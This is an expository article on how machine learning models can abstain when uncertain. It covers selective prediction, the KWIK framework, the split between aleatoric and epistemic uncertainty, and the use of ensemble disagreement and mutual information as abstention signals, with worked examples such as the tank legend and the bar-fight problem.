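# Ensemble disagreement and Bayesian deep learning as ways for a model to know what it does not know

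## Abstaining from prediction, and the kinds of uncertainty behind it

Selective prediction, also known as prediction with a reject option, lets a machine learning model abstain instead of making a prediction. The model needs a way to distinguish the inputs it can handle from those it cannot, and one family of methods does this by comparing several predictions for the same input. Deep ensembles train several neural networks of the same design on the same data from different random seeds. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly, switching off random units each time. Bayesian neural networks have a probability distribution over their weights instead of single values. All three methods treat wide disagreement among the predictions as a sign that the model lacks the information to make a reliable prediction, and the system can then pass the input to a person.

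A well-known story illustrates why a model might need to abstain from prediction. In the version that the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky told in 2008, the US Army wanted a neural network that could find camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained one on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then classified another 100 photographs from the same collection without a mistake. The Pentagon ran its own tests and found the network no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

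Two rules, "there is a tank" and "the sky is cloudy", fit every photograph in that collection. The 100 held-out photographs could not distinguish between the rules because, like the training set, they included no tanks in sunshine and no empty landscapes under cloud. The right response to a photograph of a tank in sunshine would have been to ask the users which rule they meant.

The events probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, which contradict one another about the decade, the kind of tank, the landscape and which set of pictures was sunny. The essay traces the story to a probable origin in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk about a tank-detecting network and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No known record confirms his suggestion,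 and the Army-funded project he was probably criticising appears to have filtered absolute brightness out of its images. The essay also argues that present-day image networks are unlikely to fail in exactly this way, partly because engineers routinely train them on artificially brightened and darkened copies of each picture. The story is still a clear example of ambiguous training data.

### Why alignment researchers wanted a learner that asks

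Arbital, a website of explanatory pieces on AI alignment, has an article on the subject that uses the name "inductive ambiguity" for cases in which more than one simple concept fits the data. The learner should find out which concept its users had in mind, even if one is much simpler than the others.

This resembles active learning, in which a learner picks examples and asks someone to label them. The Arbital article gives a reason to think that active learning may not be enough. A network would probably learn brightness first because it is a very simple rule. If the learner then asked about cases near the boundary of that rule, it would show the user random patches of pixels of medium brightness. The user, unaware of the problem, would label them all "not tanks", and the learner would end up with a very precise brightness threshold without having learned what a tank is. It needs to search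 for rival rules instead. One approach the article suggests is to block the concept that the model has already learned, train again, and see whether a substantially different concept emerges.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was less worried about the inductive problem. He commented on the article that a moderately sophisticated system could probably infer what was going on, for instance by predicting what a person would say about two proposed labels for an unusual image. He thought the remaining difficulty would be giving the system goals that lead it to ask. His view is plausible for a system with broad knowledge of people, but a classifier that has processed only labelled photographs lacks that knowledge and still faces the inductive problem.

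In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, put inductive ambiguity first among eight research topics. They argued that human values are too complex to write down, so systems will have to learn them from examples and will eventually meet situations that the examples do not settle. A safe system would recognise when it is too inexperienced to make a decision and consult a person, but only when necessary. Because a single mistake is catastrophic in some settings, they wanted an unusually strict guarantee, such as "after a certain period, the system makes no significant mistakes", which a method that is right 95% of the time does not meet.

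Taylor and colleagues saw some promise in Bayesian classifiers, which consider many sets of parameter values instead of settling on one. A classifier with a parameter for how much light levels matter would become especially uncertain about the photographs whose label depends on that parameter. In practice, it is hard to include the right parameters and to track the probabilities efficiently. Ordinary neural networks do not flag ambiguities by default, and Taylor and colleagues called them notoriously overconfident. They mentioned Monte Carlo dropout, then very new, as progress on this problem.

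They also discussed "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, in which a learner predicts only when all the hypotheses that remain plausible agree, and abstains a limited number of times. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tanks and another about brightness would abstain on the first photograph on which they disagreed, and a person would supply the label. Efficient algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite sets or linear rules in few dimensions, and Taylor and colleagues left the extension to neural networks as an open problem. The guarantees also require realizability, the assumption that the true rule is among the hypotheses the learner considers. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk on the same research agenda, acknowledges that this assumption will not hold in realistic settings, because the actual universe is too large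 to fit inside the learner.

### Abstention, coverage and selective risk

Selective prediction is much older than these concerns, and it supplies the vocabulary for measuring any learner that may abstain. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, put its age at 60 years when they wrote. A selective classifier has two parts: an ordinary classifier $f$, and a selection function $g$ that equals 1 where the classifier should answer and 0 where it should not. On an input $x$ the output is

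$$(f,g)(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x)=1,\\ \bot & \text{if } g(x)=0.\end{cases}$$

The symbol ⊥ stands for abstention, the answer "I don't know". Coverage is the share of inputs that the learner answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs alone:

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi},$$

where $y$ is the true label and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

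Suppose a network misclassifies 70 of 1,000 photographs, an error rate of 7%. It then abstains on 200 photographs, including 54 of the 70 it got wrong. Its coverage, the share of photographs it still answers, is 80%, and its selective risk, the error rate on those answers, is 16 in 800, or 2%. Abstaining on 200 photographs at random would leave about 56 mistakes in 800 answers, which is still 7%, so the benefit of abstaining depends on how well the signal used to choose the photographs identifies likely mistakes.

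In practice, the learner usually gives each input a score and abstains when the score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, selective risk too. A curve of risk against coverage shows the available trade-offs, and there are two common ways to choose a point on it. Chow's rule, which *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) presents as the classical solution, compares the expected losses from answering and abstaining. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of $c$, a prediction that is right with probability $p$ has an expected loss of $1-p$, so the learner should answer when $p \geq 1-c$. With $c = 0.1$, it answers when it is at least 90% sure. Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred to set a target for selective risk and seek the largest coverage that meets it, because it is often hard to assign a meaningful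 loss to an abstention, such as an autopilot handing control back to the driver. Chow's rule needs correct probabilities, whereas a risk target needs only a score that ranks doubtful inputs below safe ones.

According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener showed in 2010 that with a finite set of hypotheses and no noise in the labels, a selective learner can answer without any errors while its coverage approaches 100% as data accumulate. This result doesn't hold when the labels are noisy, because some errors then have nothing to do with a lack of data.

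### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose one coin is known from long experience to be fair, while another has never been tossed and might be biased to any degree in either direction. The sensible probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both, but for different reasons. The fair coin's uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness in the outcome and can't be reduced by more data of the same kind. A good part of the untossed coin's uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, and a few hundred tosses would remove most of that part. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the error in estimating a coin's probability of heads shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ tosses, so halving the error takes four times the data.

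Bayesian statistics makes the contrast exact. A prior is a probability distribution over the hypotheses a learner considers, fixed before any data arrive. The posterior is the distribution after the data have arrived, in which each hypothesis has its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the data, rescaled so that the total is one. Let $\alpha$ be a coin's chance of landing heads. For the fair coin the whole distribution sits on $\alpha = 1/2$. For the untossed coin a natural prior spreads evenly over all values from 0 to 1, and the predicted probability of heads is the average

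$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) use this calculation in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* to show that averaging over hypotheses removes the difference between knowing that a coin is fair and knowing nothing about it. Before averaging, the two cases differ in the spread of the hypotheses. The variance of $\alpha$ is 0 for the coin known to be fair and 1/12 for the coin about which nothing is known.

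Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that a system forced to answer may have no use for the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty, but add that it becomes relevant once the system can refuse, delay or gather information. Even then, its relevance depends on why the system abstains. If the aim is to keep selective risk low, both coins are equally bad, since any guess about the next toss is wrong half the time. If the aim is to decide when to ask for help, only the untossed coin is worth asking about. The tank in sunshine is also worth asking about, because one label from a user would settle which rule applies.

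The division is less clean than in the coin example. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of objects that overlap when the learner measures one feature and separate completely when it measures two. Uncertainty that no amount of one-feature data could remove can therefore be removed by measuring a second feature. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for many distinct quantities. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) concludes that no exact split is possible, and cites experiments in which estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of epistemic uncertainty did. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, treat the split as a modelling convention. It is still useful for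 asking what a given signal responds to, as long as the label on an estimate isn't taken as proof of what it measures.

### Confidence, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

The abstention signal that takes the least computation is softmax confidence, which an ordinary classifier already provides. The network computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the largest, 0.67, is the softmax confidence. It can be high even when the answer is wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image network misclassified, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% confidence and the other as a stone wall with 88%.

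A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the photographs it labels with 80% confidence have the right label. Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for confidence to be useful in deciding when to abstain. A network that has 99% confidence in every correct answer and 97% in every wrong one is badly calibrated, but abstaining below 98% would remove all its mistakes. A network that is right 93% of the time and has 93% confidence on every input is calibrated overall, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding when to abstain.

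All these properties hold relative to some population of inputs, and the population can change. Dataset shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs in training and in use. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros in which the accuracy of a car recogniser trained on one collection of images fell from 57% to 36% on cars from another collection. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind absent from training. The MIRI talk gives the example of a wild cat shown to a classifier trained only on house cats and dogs. The training pictures do not settle whether it counts as a cat. Other such inputs belong to none of the known classes. A teapot is neither a cat nor a dog, but the softmax outputs for those two classes will still sum to one.

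Distribution shift can make a model's uncertainty estimate wrong as well as its prediction. Many tosses of a coin give a narrow, reliable range for its bias, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the range no longer applies if someone has since swapped the coin. Similarly, an abstention threshold chosen on familiar data may not work on unfamiliar inputs, where a model most needs to abstain.

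Comparing several networks is a way to try to recover the range of hypotheses that a single softmax output does not show. If several networks were trained on the tank photographs, some might rely on the tanks and others on the sky. They would then disagree about a photograph of a tank in sunshine, even if each was confident. If all of them relied on the sky, they would agree and be wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard among the methods they survey, but that ranking is only relative to other methods. It does not show whether a learner can use disagreement among networks to decide when to abstain.

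## The knows-what-it-knows standard

The knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) framework that interested Taylor and colleagues defines exactly what an ideal abstaining learner would achieve, which helps in judging whether disagreement is a good enough signal for abstention. Li, Littman and Walsh introduced the framework in *Knows What It Knows* (2008), and a journal version followed in 2011. They were working on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting, so its own choices determine what data it gets. Some of the algorithms proven to be efficient, such as Rmax, separated the probabilities that the agent had already estimated accurately from those that needed more experience, and encouraged the agent to visit the less familiar situations. Li and colleagues turned this separation into a definition for supervised learning in general.

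Their opening example shows why the separation matters. An agent repeatedly crosses a small network of roads and wants the cheapest route. Each road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The true weights, which the agent doesn't know, are (1, 2, 0). On its first trip it takes the middle route, which costs 13, and observes that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and a road with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Weights of (1, 1, 1) fit these observations perfectly but give an estimate of 14 for the top route, whose true cost is 12. An agent that trusts these weights will take the middle route forever. Its predictions about the roads it uses are all correct, so it never gets the data that would correct its estimate for the top route.

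An agent that tracks which costs the data determine would notice that the top route includes a road with features (0, 0, 1), whose cost could still be anything. It could assume for now that the road is free, try the top route and find that this route is the cheapest.

### The definition

A KWIK problem has a set of inputs $X$, a set of outputs $Y$ and a hypothesis class $H$ of functions from $X$ to $Y$. Under realizability, $H$ includes the true rule, $h^*$. The learner knows $H$, the largest acceptable error $\varepsilon$ in an answer, and the largest acceptable probability $\delta$ of failure.

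1. The environment chooses $h^*$ from $H$ adversarially, so the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible choice.
2. At each step the environment chooses an input $x$, again adversarially.
3. The learner responds with a prediction $\hat{y}$ or with ⊥.
4. Every prediction must satisfy $|\hat{y} - h^*(x)| \leq \varepsilon$. A single prediction outside this range makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most $\delta$.
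5. After ⊥, the learner observes the correct output, possibly with noise.
6. The total number of ⊥ responses in a run must not exceed a bound $B(\varepsilon, \delta)$, which should ideally be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the parameters that define $H$, such as its number of dimensions.

The definition excludes learners that avoid mistakes by always abstaining, as well as learners that always guess. The learner sees the correct output only after it abstains, so it gets no feedback on its predictions.

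When outcomes are random, $h^*(x)$ can stand for a probability, and the learner has to estimate that probability to within $\varepsilon$ rather than predict the outcome. A KWIK learner that has seen enough tosses of a fair coin can therefore answer "one half" and count as accurate, even though the next toss is unpredictable. In this version of the problem, the learner abstains because of epistemic uncertainty, not because of aleatoric uncertainty alone.

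### Keeping every hypothesis that fits

If $H$ is finite and the observations contain no noise, the enumeration algorithm satisfies the definition. The learner keeps a list, called the version space, of the hypotheses that fit every observation so far. If they all predict the same output for a new input, the learner gives that prediction, which must be correct because the true rule is on the list. Otherwise, it abstains, observes the correct output and deletes every hypothesis that predicted something else. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis but never the true rule, so the learner can abstain at most $|H|-1$ times.

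Li and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a bar. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict whether there will be a fight from the list of patrons present. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 89 times. A learner that only memorised the outcome for each group might have to abstain on all 1,024 groups.

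Suppose patrons A, B and C come in on the first night. Of the 90 pairs, 21 have the instigator inside and the peacemaker elsewhere, so they predict a fight, and the other 69 predict no fight. The learner abstains, a fight breaks out, and only those 21 pairs remain. The learner can predict some nights it has never observed. If all ten patrons come in, there will be no fight, because the peacemaker must be among them. But if only A and D come in, six of the remaining pairs predict a fight and fifteen don't, so the learner abstains again.

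The enumeration algorithm abstains when the hypotheses that fit the data disagree. Disagreement is a reliable signal here because the algorithm compares every such hypothesis in the class. A few trained networks are only a sample of the possible fits, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

### Linear regression without noise

The enumeration bound is useless for regression because the weights can take infinitely many values, but the same principle still works. Suppose a noiseless linear rule has three features and true weights $(2, -1, w_3)$, and the learner starts without knowing any of them. The following run shows which weights remain possible before each response.

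| Input | Weights that fit the data so far | Response | Output observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | any | ⊥ | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | first weight is 2, others free | ⊥ | −1 |
| (3, 2, 0) | first two are 2 and −1, third free | 4 | none |
| (0, 0, 1) | first two are 2 and −1, third free | ⊥ | $w_3$ |

The learner can answer on (3, 2, 0) because that input is three times the first plus twice the second, which makes its output $3 \times 2 + 2 \times (-1) = 4$ whatever the third weight is. In general, if a new input $x$ is a combination of earlier inputs $x_i$ with coefficients $a_i$, then

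$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \sum_i a_i x_i = \sum_i a_i\, y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the output observed for $x_i$. The right-hand side contains no unknown weights. The set of all such combinations is the span of the past inputs, and the learner answers only inside it. An abstention adds a new direction to the span each time, and three-dimensional space has only three independent directions, so the learner abstains at most three times. With $d$ features, the bound is $d$.

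Ordinary regression does not make this distinction. It commonly defaults to the smallest weights that fit the data, which after the first two observations would be (2, −1, 0). These weights correctly give 4 for (3, 2, 0), but they also give 4 for (3, 2, 5), where the correct output is $4 + 5w_3$. The KWIK learner would abstain on (3, 2, 5). It would abstain even on (3, 2, 0.01), because $w_3$ could be any size and so could the error. If $w_3$ were known to be between −10 and 10, the learner could answer 4 with an error of at most 0.1.

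The learner may not know whether the relationship is linear. Li and colleagues address this by running several KWIK learners together. In one of their examples, the first learner assumes that the output is the distance from some unknown point on a line, and the second assumes that the output is a linear function of the input. They observe an output of 2 for the input 2 and an output of 4 for the input 8. Both learners now fit the data exactly and can make predictions. For the input 1, the first predicts 3 and the second predicts 5/3. Because these predictions differ, the combined learner abstains, observes that the correct output is 3, and discards the second learner. The number of abstentions is at most the sum of the individual bounds plus one for each learner that it might have to discard.

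### Why noise makes learning costlier

A coin shows the effect of noise in its simplest form. If the learner could directly observe the coin's probability of heads, it would abstain once and then know the answer. It sees only heads or tails, so it has to abstain repeatedly and average the results. The number of abstentions that suffices is

$$B(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}.$$

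To get within 0.1 of the true probability with a 5% chance of failure, the learner needs 185 tosses. Getting within 0.05 takes 738. Reducing the chance of failure requires far fewer extra tosses, and going from 5% to 1% while staying within 0.1 raises the number only to 265.

In linear regression, combining observations also combines their noise. The answer for (3, 2, 0) is three times one observation plus twice another. If the noise in each observation is independent and has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the answer is $(9 + 4)\sigma^2 = 13\sigma^2$. The learner would need to average 13 observations of each input to make the answer as precise as one direct observation. So the span of past inputs is no longer enough to decide when to answer. The learner must also consider how many observations it has in each direction and how far the new input is from them.

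Strehl and Littman developed an algorithm that does this, which Li and colleagues present as the noisy counterpart of the example above. The algorithm abstains when either of two measures of certainty is too low. One measure reflects the number and closeness of earlier samples, and the other reflects how suitable those samples are for estimating the weights. The algorithm provably abstains at most $\tilde{O}(d^3/\varepsilon^4)$ times, where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. Doubling the number of features $d$ multiplies this bound by about 8, and halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by about 16. The algorithm may abstain far less often in practice, but the bound is much larger than the $d$ abstentions in the noiseless case.

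Noise also makes it harder to eliminate hypotheses. In the bar example, one quiet night rules out every pair that predicted a fight. If the hypotheses are about the *probability* of a fight, a single night can't refute any of them. Li and colleagues instead add up each hypothesis's squared errors on the inputs where the hypotheses disagree, and discard the one with the larger total once the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For two rival hypotheses, a permitted error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, their bound is about 3,300 abstentions, compared with one in the noiseless case. In 2008 they knew of no general way to convert a noiseless KWIK algorithm into a noisy one.

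### More than a low average error

The selective risk of 2% in the earlier photograph example is an average over a particular collection. If users later send mostly photographs like the 16 that the network still got wrong, the selective risk could rise to nearly 100%. Guarantees in the probably approximately correct (PAC) framework, a standard theory of learning, have the same weakness because they assume that training and test inputs come from one fixed distribution. A KWIK guarantee makes no assumption about the distribution of inputs, so it covers dataset shift as long as the true rule stays the same and belongs to $H$.

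The probability $\delta$ also applies to the whole run, which is much stricter than allowing each answer the same probability of error. A learner whose answers each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong would give 1,000 answers without a mistake in only about one run in 23,000. A KWIK learner with $\delta = 0.01$ would do so in at least 99 runs out of 100.

The older mistake-bound model also allows adversarial inputs, but its learner must answer every time, and the theory limits the total number of wrong answers. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes KWIK as a strict restriction of this model that permits no wrong answers. Any KWIK learner for a yes-or-no problem can become a mistake-bound learner with the same bound by guessing wherever it would have abstained. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) points out that KWIK corresponds to an infinite loss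 for a mistake and a finite loss for an abstention, if the learner sees the correct label every time. Under Chow's rule, a learner with these losses would answer only when certain.

The definition limits how many times the learner abstains, but not when. The learner in the regression example might receive a million inputs whose third feature is zero before it first receives (0, 0, 1). Its coverage would be almost 100% by then, but it would still need someone to supply the answer. With high probability, a KWIK learner meets Taylor and colleagues' strict standard from its first answer, but the definition does not give a date after which the person can stop being available.

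### The price for rich classes

Avoiding every mistake can require exponentially many abstentions, even for rules that are easy to learn by guessing. One example is conjunctions, which label an object positive if it has every required feature. The learner must find out which features are required. A mistake-bound learner can start with the strictest possible rule and guess "negative" whenever it is unsure. If the guess is wrong, the object was positive, so the learner can drop every requirement the object didn't meet. With $n$ features, it makes at most $n+1$ mistakes. Li and colleagues note that a KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ abstentions for the same task.

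The reason is that a negative label can carry very little information. With ten features, there are 252 kinds of object that have exactly five of them. For each kind, the rule that requires exactly those five features labels that kind positive and the other 251 negative. Suppose the true rule requires all ten features, so that all 252 kinds are negative. After 251 negative labels, the rule that makes the last kind positive still fits the data, so the learner has to abstain on that kind too. It therefore abstains on all 252 kinds, while the guessing learner makes at most 11 mistakes. With 40 features, about 138 billion kinds of object have exactly half of them, and the learner could have to abstain on every one.

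Allowing even a few mistakes changes the numbers considerably. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) describes an earlier algorithm for finite classes that makes at most $k$ mistakes and abstains at most

$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

times. For a class of one million hypotheses, the enumeration algorithm's bound is 999,999 abstentions. Permitting one mistake reduces it to 2,000, and permitting two reduces it to 300. Whether this is a good bargain depends on the mistake. It would be for a spam filter, but not where a single mistake is catastrophic.

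A limit on all abstentions is also a poor fit for a system that keeps meeting inputs it shouldn't answer. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) observes that KWIK treats abstention as a short-term action, needed only until the learner has learned enough. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), by contrast, an adversary inserts corrupted inputs among ordinary ones, and only abstentions on the ordinary inputs count against the learner. There is still a trade-off between mistakes and wrongful abstentions. Over $T$ inputs, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, some adversary can force the learner into either on the order of $T^{\alpha}$ mistakes or on the order of $T^{1-\alpha}$ wrongful abstentions. With a million inputs and $\alpha = 1/2$, both quantities are on the order of 1,000. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction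 under Adversarial Injections* (2026) notes that in this kind of setting the learner also never finds out which of its abstentions counted against it.

### When the true rule is outside the class

All the accuracy guarantees above depend on realizability. Suppose the true rule in the regression example also includes an interaction between the first two features, so that the output is $2x_1 - x_2 + w_3x_3 + 0.5x_1x_2$. The observations for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are still 2 and −1, because the interaction is zero for both. The learner still answers 4 on (3, 2, 0), because every linear rule that fits the data gives 4, but the correct output is now 7. Since the learner didn't abstain, it doesn't observe the correct output and can't detect the error.

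The enumeration algorithm can sometimes detect that the true rule is missing from its list, because an observation may contradict every hypothesis on it. This can't happen when the only outputs are yes and no, because the learner observes an output only when some hypotheses predict yes and others no, so at least one always survives. Li and colleagues require the limit on abstentions to hold even if the true rule is outside $H$, but accept that the answers may then be wrong.

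Enlarging $H$ to contain every possible function would guarantee that it included the true rule. But the learner would then abstain on every input it hadn't seen before, because for each possible output, some function that fits the data would give that output. A useful class has to exclude some rules, and the KWIK definition doesn't help to decide whether the true rule is among those excluded.

Li and colleagues left the unrealizable case as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, assumed only that some hypothesis in the class is within a distance $\Delta$ of the true rule, where the learner knows $\Delta$. They proved that an efficient learner under this assumption still leads to efficient reinforcement learning, but found that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems. The regression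 example suggests one source of difficulty. If each output can differ from the best linear rule by up to $\Delta$, the answer on (3, 2, 0) can be wrong by as much as $6\Delta$, because the learner multiplies the two earlier deviations by 3 and 2 and the new output has its own deviation. Repeating the observations doesn't help, because these deviations, unlike random noise, need not average out.

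## Disagreement as a measure of missing knowledge

The enumeration algorithm compares every hypothesis that fits the data. A neural network has too many possible weight settings for that, so a practical learner compares a small collection of predictors, often five or ten. Each predictor, called a member, can be a separately trained network, one run of a network with dropout, or one draw from a Bayesian posterior. Disagreement is the spread of the members' predictions on a single input.

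A single network provides no disagreement to measure. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that a learner with only one predictive distribution treats that distribution as exactly known, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero by construction. With several members, two standard formulas split the total uncertainty into a part the members agree on and a part that comes from their differences.

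### Splitting variance and entropy

Suppose $M$ members predict how many minutes a journey will take. Member $m$ gives a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The combined prediction treats the outcome $y$ as if a randomly chosen member had generated it. The deviation of $y$ from $\bar\mu$ is then $(y-\mu_m) + (\mu_m-\bar\mu)$. Squaring this and averaging removes the cross-term, because $y-\mu_m$ averages zero for any given member. What remains is

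$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The average of the members' own variances is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If three members predict 10, 12 and 14 minutes, each with a variance of 1, the total variance is 3.67, of which 1 is aleatoric and 2.67 epistemic.

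Classification uses entropy instead. The entropy of a prediction $p$ over classes $k$ is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$. It is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. Let $p_m$ be member $m$'s prediction and $\bar p$ the mean prediction. Mutual information measures how far the members are, on average, from that mean:

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{mk} \log_2 \frac{p_{mk}}{\bar p_k}.$$

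The logarithm of the ratio is a difference of two logarithms. The part with $\log_2 p_{mk}$ adds up to minus the members' mean entropy. In the other part, averaging $p_{mk}$ over the members gives $\bar p_k$, so it adds up to the entropy of the mean prediction. Rearranging gives

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + I .$$

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. If one member is right, the mean entropy is the average uncertainty about the outcome that would remain after learning which one, and it serves as the aleatoric estimate. Mutual information is the average uncertainty that learning this would remove, and it serves as the epistemic estimate. It is zero only when all the members make the same prediction.

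In the bar example from the KWIK framework, each pair of instigator and peacemaker predicts a fight or no fight with certainty, so the mean entropy is zero and all the uncertainty is mutual information. On the first night, 21 of the 90 pairs predict a fight, so the mutual information is 0.78 bits. The enumeration algorithm abstains exactly when the mutual information is above zero.

### Four cases

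The following table applies the entropy split to four members that each give a probability that a photograph contains a tank.

| Members' predictions | Total (bits) | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two 0.9 and two 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| All 0.99, and there is a tank | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| All 0.99, and there is no tank | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The total can't distinguish four undecided members from two confident pairs that contradict each other, but mutual information can. Neither can distinguish confidently right members from confidently wrong ones, and no score computed from the members' predictions could, because those predictions are identical in the last two rows.

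Which number should trigger abstention depends on what the abstention is for. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* derives measures of uncertainty from the decision at hand. It defines the uncertainty of a prediction as the loss the learner expects from its best action. This gives the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome. For selective risk, it gives one minus the largest probability in the mean prediction, which is 0.5 in both of the first two rows. A learner that abstained only when mutual information was high would still answer when all the ensemble members give 0.5, and would be wrong half the time.

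### The argument for abstaining on disagreement

The argument has four premises:

1. Members differ on inputs whose answer the data leave open.
2. Members agree on inputs whose answer the data settle.
3. Some threshold on disagreement separates these two groups of inputs.
4. The same threshold still separates them on unfamiliar inputs.

When outcomes are random, the "answer" here is a probability, as in the KWIK definition.

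The argument needs all four premises. If members can agree on an open question, the learner will sometimes give the confident wrong answer in the last row of the table. If they differ on settled questions, it abstains needlessly and loses coverage. If the amounts of disagreement on open and settled questions overlap, every threshold allows one failure or the other. If the threshold stops working on unfamiliar inputs, it fails on the inputs where it matters most.

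Under realizability, the enumeration algorithm satisfies all four premises with a threshold of zero. For a few trained networks, the premises are empirical claims, and each can hold on some data and fail on other data. Whether the first two hold depends largely on how the learner produces the ensemble's members. The third also depends on how disagreement is measured, because a poor summary of the members' predictions can obscure a distinction present in them.

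### What mutual information responds to

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) listed properties that a measure of ignorance should have and found that mutual information lacks several of them. One of their examples amounts to the untossed coin, whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. If an even spread over these values represents complete ignorance, epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum. Total uncertainty is 1 bit, but the average entropy of a coin over these values is $1/(2\ln 2)$, or 0.72 bits, so mutual information is only 0.28 bits. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a learner that is sure the coin has either two heads or two tails but doesn't know which, even though that learner knows more. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses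 rather than ignorance.

This is less of a defect for a learner that can ask questions, because mutual information measures how much the learner can expect to learn from one observation. One toss would settle whether the first coin is two-headed or two-tailed, but would reveal little about the completely unknown coin. The example does show, however, that a low score is not evidence that the learner knows the answer.

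Mutual information depends on where the predictions lie as well as how far apart they are. Wimmer and colleagues compare an even spread of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 with an equally wide one from 0.45 to 0.85, and find that the second, which is further from 0.5, has higher mutual information. They report 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Direct integration gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the effect has the direction they describe but is small in this example. It can be much larger near certainty. Two members that give 0.89 and 0.99 agree on the label, and their mutual information is 0.037 bits. Two that give 0.4 and 0.6 favour different labels and are twice as far apart, but their mutual information is only 0.029 bits. With a threshold between these values, the learner would abstain on the first input, where its members agree on the label, and answer the second, where they disagree.

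Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, provide a result that makes this behaviour look more reasonable. They prove that for a large number $n$ of training examples, and two classes, mutual information in natural units is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{v}{2p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the true probability of one class and $v$ is the variance of the model's estimate of it. The variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so ten times as much data leaves about a tenth of the mutual information, as one would want from a measure of reducible uncertainty. The denominator is smallest when the outcome is nearly certain. Jain and Bates find this intuitive: if the outcome is almost certain and the prediction still varies, there is a lot left to learn. Their theorem assumes that the model is well specified, which is the realizability assumption again, along with several conditions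 on smoothness that are hard to verify for neural networks.

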